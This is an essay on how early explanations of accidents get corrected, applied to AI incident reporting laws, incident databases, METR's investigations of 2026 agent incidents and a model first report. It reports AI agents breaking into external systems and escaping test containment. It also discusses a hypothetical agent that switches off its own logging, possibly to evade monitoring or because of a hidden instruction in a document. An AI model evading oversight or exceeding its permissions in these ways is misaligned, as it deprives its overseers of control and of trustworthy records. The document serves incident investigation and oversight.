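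If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.1 means that the average person who saw the false claim and its correction was more misled than about 54 per cent of people who never saw the claim. For a *d* of 0.75 to 1.06, the figure is about 77 to 86 per cent. The reviews covered different sets of studies, which may explain much of the difference between their results. Both found that the false claim still had some influence after it was corrected, but neither is evidence that corrections are useless.

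Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original mistake. Corrections worked less well after a delay, after people had repeated the false claim, or when the claim had come from a credible source. Johnson and Seifert got a different result on delay, but the delay in their study lasted only a few messages. Chan and colleagues found that detailed corrections changed more minds than simple denials, but were also associated with more persistence of the false belief.

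An official who withdraws an explanation should give the real cause if anyone knows it. In the Illinois water pump case, denying a Russian intrusion leaves people wondering about the login from Russia unless they are also told that the contractor logged in while on holiday there. Early in an investigation, though, officials may learn that an explanation is wrong before they know the real cause. This is a good reason to avoid naming a cause on weak evidence, even when the same evidence justifies a precaution.

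### Speaking early or staying silent

Negroni, a journalist who covers aviation, argues that reporters should analyse the facts themselves instead of waiting for officials. After an airliner carrying a Brazilian football team crashed in Colombia, she found that its range was about 2,000 miles and the planned flight was about 1,800. She reported that it might have run out of fuel, and investigators later confirmed that it had. She adds that outsiders and journalists have overturned official findings, including the first verdict of pilot error after an Air New Zealand aircraft hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica.

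One objection is that Negroni chose cases in which the speculation proved right. After the Lion Air crash, the early clue about recent maintenance was true and relevant, but on its own it pointed towards the airline and away from the aircraft's design. Her argument is stronger for speculation like her own about the fuel, where she gave readers two numbers they could check and presented her conclusion as a possibility.

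*Defining 'Most Suitable and Quickest'* (Werfelman, 2020) reports on a debate at an air safety conference about whether a faster official release of the Indonesian findings might have prevented the Ethiopian crash. Speed alone seems unlikely to have prevented it, since the FAA had described the hazard four months before the Ethiopian crash and KNKT had published the recorder data more than three months before it. Boeing's simulator result and the FAA's crash estimate might have made more difference, but the public saw neither until late 2019.

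AVweb editor Russ Niles argues for silence in *Let's Leave Crash Theories To The Real Experts*. After a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, respected news organisations mistook clips from a flight simulator for footage of the accident. They published corrections, but Niles expects the false images to circulate forever. He also objects to an unsupported theory about the crash that he considers disrespectful to the dead crew.

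Niles is right that false footage and accusations without evidence are problems. But checking the footage before publishing it would have prevented the first, and reporters can discuss a possible hazard without accusing anyone. Withholding information also has risks. The FAA left the name MCAS out of its directive to avoid confusing pilots, so it told them what to do without explaining the system they might have to counteract.

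The FAA could have avoided both problems by telling pilots that an automatic system called MCAS might push the nose down repeatedly after one false reading, that the cutout switches would stop it, and that investigators did not yet know what part it had played in the Lion Air accident. Officials had enough evidence for all three statements by mid-November 2018, and the final report contradicted none of them.

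## Reporting AI incidents quickly

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA decided for itself how much to tell pilots about MCAS. Lawmakers have begun to decide what a company must report in the first days after an AI incident, and to whom. The deadlines are so short that any explanation in these reports will usually be an early one.

### What the laws require

| Law | Deadline | Must the report state a cause? | Later correction |
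|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | Only that the AI system probably caused the incident | A complete report must follow an incomplete one |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No | Probably optional |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment and in the safety parts of machines. The company that provides such a system must report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. Establishing this requires knowing much less than explaining why the system failed. A hospital might know within a day that its software had sent a sick patient home, but need months to learn why.

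The company must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. It may submit an incomplete report first and finish it later, but the article does not expressly require it to correct a complete report that turns out to be wrong.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but probably binds almost nobody yet. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the rules defining a high-risk system start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will stay exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

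Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's law sets a much shorter deadline. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists what a New York report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. California requires the same four items, and neither list includes a cause. In California, a developer that learns more after filing may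 amend its report but does not have to. New York rewrote its law to follow California's closely, so the same is probably true there.

The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

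These laws may also miss the incidents people could learn the most from. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No injuries have been reported from the Claude models that broke into real companies during tests, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. A company could probably comply with SB 53 without reporting such a case.

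Under either American deadline, the authorities would have received only the early explanations of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July and withdrew its explanation of them 47 days later. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, and it published its fuller account 37 days later. California's law would not have required either company to replace its early explanation. Short deadlines are still useful because they let authorities warn others and ask for evidence before it disappears. But requiring an update after two or three months would improve the accuracy of the record more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

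### How press reports become records

Researchers learn about most AI incidents from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors group articles about the same event under one number and write a short description. They can add later articles and responses, and readers can view a record's history.

*Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database covers the strike on the school in Minab in careful terms. Its title says that a "purportedly" AI-enabled system was "reportedly" implicated, and the record lists Palantir and Anthropic as "alleged" developers. The description mentions that the military may have relied on outdated target data.

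The labels below that description are worded much less carefully. A program assigned them using a classification from MIT, giving "AI" as the main cause, "unintentional" as the intent, and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. The record cites only two articles, and in the headline of one, the Guardian disputes the blame placed on AI. The classification is based on which cause the material *presents* as the main one, so "AI" may be a fair label for part of the coverage. But anyone who downloads the database and counts the labels will see only "AI", without "presents", "purportedly" or "reportedly".

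In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), editors Kevin Paeth, Daniel Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that uncertainty is unavoidable when recording incidents. They recommend designing records to allow for doubt about the cause, the extent of the harm and the technical details. The Minab record allows for this doubt in its description but not in its labels.

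The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more heavily on automation. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic as having "escaped controlled environments during security tests". That description fits OpenAI's agents better than Anthropic's models, which already had an open internet connection. The record also combines several incidents at the two companies, so counting records doesn't give the number of incidents.

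An invented example shows how much such labels could distort a count. Suppose AI is the main cause of 30 per cent of incidents. The press presents it as the main cause in 90 per cent of those, and wrongly does so in 40 per cent of the rest. The database will then label 55 per cent of its incidents "AI" (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4), and fewer than half of those labels will be right. If reporters become more careful and wrongly blame AI in only 20 per cent of the other incidents, the share labelled "AI" drops to 41 per cent. A researcher might mistake this change in reporting for an improvement in the safety of AI systems.

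Anyone counting causes should separate incidents with a completed investigation from those with only press coverage, and keep an "undetermined" category. AI incident databases are safer for finding incidents and learning which kinds of harm reporters notice than for counting causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public data usually lacks the evidence, such as an agent's chain of thought, needed to explain what the agent did. Investigators have to get that evidence from the company involved, because better labels in a database won't provide it.

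### Investigators who need an invitation

In 2026 outsiders got such evidence by agreement with the companies. On 28 July METR published a list of questions that an independent investigator should ask after a misalignment incident. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
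4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones on METR's own list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could have shifted blame from its models to the test. It was still a good question, because the test's impossible tasks probably contributed.

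The agreement left out three topics on METR's list: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. An air accident investigator would normally examine all of these. Without examining them, METR could describe what the agents had done but could not judge whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

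OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR had given the company more than 100 in private. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Even a company that behaves well can therefore have some influence over an investigation, because it can refuse the next one.

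Anthropic's terms for its own incidents are broader, allowing METR to examine records from outside the incident period and staff to share confidential information with it. This should let METR look for the wider pattern that the OpenAI agreement excluded. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had also begun receiving "employee-like access" for assessing risks.

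More access for investigators has not always meant more evidence for the public. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's risk report when they reviewed it in October. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it removed nothing. METR had far more access in November, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

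### Proposals for a permanent board

A permanent board could settle its powers before an incident, instead of negotiating them with the company under investigation. The United States tried this for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. It was modelled loosely on the NTSB and had members from government and industry.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known review may have kept a wrong explanation from standing much longer. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. That September, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how they had obtained the key. By November the company had told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct its public post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

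The rest of the board's record shows what to avoid when designing a similar one. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies in the industry it examined. It never reviewed the SolarWinds break-in, which had prompted its creation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were studying Chinese intrusions into US phone companies. An executive order had created the board, so it lacked the protection that Congress gave the NTSB by making it an independent agency.

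*What investigative techniques should be used?*, written as advice for the new cyber board, recommends looking for contributing factors instead of a single root cause. It gives the example of a 2021 outage at the software company Salesforce, which blamed one engineer for a change but did not explain why the engineer had made it that way. It also notes that the comparison with aviation is limited because attackers, unlike bad weather, adapt to new defences. An AI model that can recognise and work around a safeguard may be closer to an attacker in this respect.

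Congress has considered other forms of oversight. Reuters (2026) reported in July that six House members had proposed security audits of the most powerful models by government-accredited auditors. An audit can find weaknesses before an incident but does not explain one afterwards. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions. A congressional inquiry can force organizations to hand over documents, as the House committee's work on the 737 MAX showed, but politicians choose which incidents to investigate.

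In Europe, the Commission's AI Office will have some of the powers that an accident board would need. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the Office can inspect companies, order them to keep data, demand explanations and appoint outside experts. These powers cover only certain systems. They are also meant for enforcing the law, which gives companies a reason to be guarded, so an accident board would have a better chance of learning the truth if it did not also impose fines.

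Unlike air accident investigators, an AI board would need a working copy of the model involved. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but a board could require companies to allow supervised tests of such models. The board would also need expensive computers and people who understand the newest models, many of whom work for the companies it would investigate.

### A model first report

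A company can write a better first report without waiting for a board. In the invented example below, a parcel company called Norvale reports within 72 hours on an AI agent that manages its servers.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed facts | At 2:14 a.m. on 9 March, a command from the agent's account switched off the service that records the agent's commands (cloud provider's log). By 6:50 a.m., 18,400 parcel records had disappeared (comparison with the backup). The day before, an engineer had told the agent to cut storage costs by 20 per cent (saved instruction). |
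| Unknown | Whether the agent deleted the parcel records, and whether anyone else used its account |
| Evidence preserved | The exact model version, its instructions and chain of thought, every document it had read, and the provider's log. An outside firm holds a second copy. |
| Precautions | A person must now approve any command that stops recording or deletes data |
| Next revision | 23 March, whether or not there is news |

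Each fact has its source beside it, so a reader can see that Norvale has not simply repeated what the agent wrote about itself. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system information, and details of the tools an agent used. The documents the agent read also matter, because outsiders can hide instructions in them.

The report then lists possible reasons why the recording stopped:

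| Candidate cause | Probability | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated the recordings as wasted storage | 55% | It leaves the service on when storage is free |
| A person or another program used its account | 15% | A login from an unfamiliar machine |
| A document contained a hidden instruction | 10% | The agent leaves the service on once engineers remove the document |
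| The agent wanted to avoid monitoring | 5% | It stops the service more often when it expects someone to read the recordings |
| Something else | 15% | None of the above |

These probabilities add up to 100 per cent because the report treats the candidates as alternatives. Contributing causes need a separate list because several can apply at once. Norvale already knows that one contributing cause was that the agent's account had permission to switch off its own records.

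Listing the less likely explanations matters because they call for different repairs. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that was deliberately evading oversight may find a way around the filter.

Suppose Norvale's engineers rerun the agent from just before 2:14 with storage free, and it still switches the recording off in most runs. They update the probability of each candidate explanation by multiplying it by the chance of seeing this result if that explanation were true, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the candidates.

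| Candidate cause | First probability | Chance of this result | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted storage | 55% | 10% | 0.055 | 24% |
| Someone else used the account | 15% | 5% | 0.0075 | 3% |
| Hidden instruction | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 35% |
| Avoiding monitoring | 5% | 80% | 0.04 | 18% |
| Something else | 15% | 30% | 0.045 | 20% |

A hidden instruction is now the most likely explanation, and the probability that the agent was avoiding monitoring has more than tripled. The test the engineers just ran cannot distinguish between these two explanations, so they should next remove suspicious documents and run the agent again. If the first report had mentioned only wasted storage, Norvale might have raised the storage budget and stopped investigating.

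### Objections to publishing probabilities

A company's lawyers may fear that a claimant will read "15 per cent" as a confession. According to act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps with regulators but does not stop a claimant from using the report in court. US law offers a stronger model by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Lawmakers could protect a company's list of candidate causes in the same way. The protection should not cover observed facts, because a company could then use it to hide an omission like Cruise's.

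Publishing details can also help attackers, especially before the company has repaired the weakness. Norvale could give the authorities the full report and publish a shorter one, stating what kind of information it has left out, as METR does. It should still write the confidential version as carefully as the public one. The report of a Russian attack on the Illinois water pump was also meant for a limited audience, but its untested guess reached the press within about a week.

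Rounding percentages to the nearest five or ten is sensible, because nobody can distinguish a 55 per cent chance from a 57 per cent chance after three days. Replacing the numbers with words like "likely" would hide the uncertainty without reducing it, because readers disagree about what such words mean. Outsiders can also use the numbers to check a company's judgement over many incidents. One common measure, the *Brier score*, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the cause proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. Lower scores are better, so a company that gives 90 per cent to a wrong cause does worse (0.81) than one that gives it 60 per cent (0.36). The score can be calculated only if someone later establishes the cause, which is another reason to fix a date for revision.

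The hardest objection to answer is that some readers will ignore the probabilities. "Company admits AI may have evaded monitoring" would be an accurate headline about a 5 per cent possibility, and the idea could stay with readers after Norvale had ruled it out. A list of candidates may make this less likely by giving readers other causes to reason from, as the arson evidence did in Johnson and Seifert's experiments. But their participants did not read lists with probabilities, so the result may not carry over. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving some readers Norvale's list and others a report that names only the leading cause, then correcting both.
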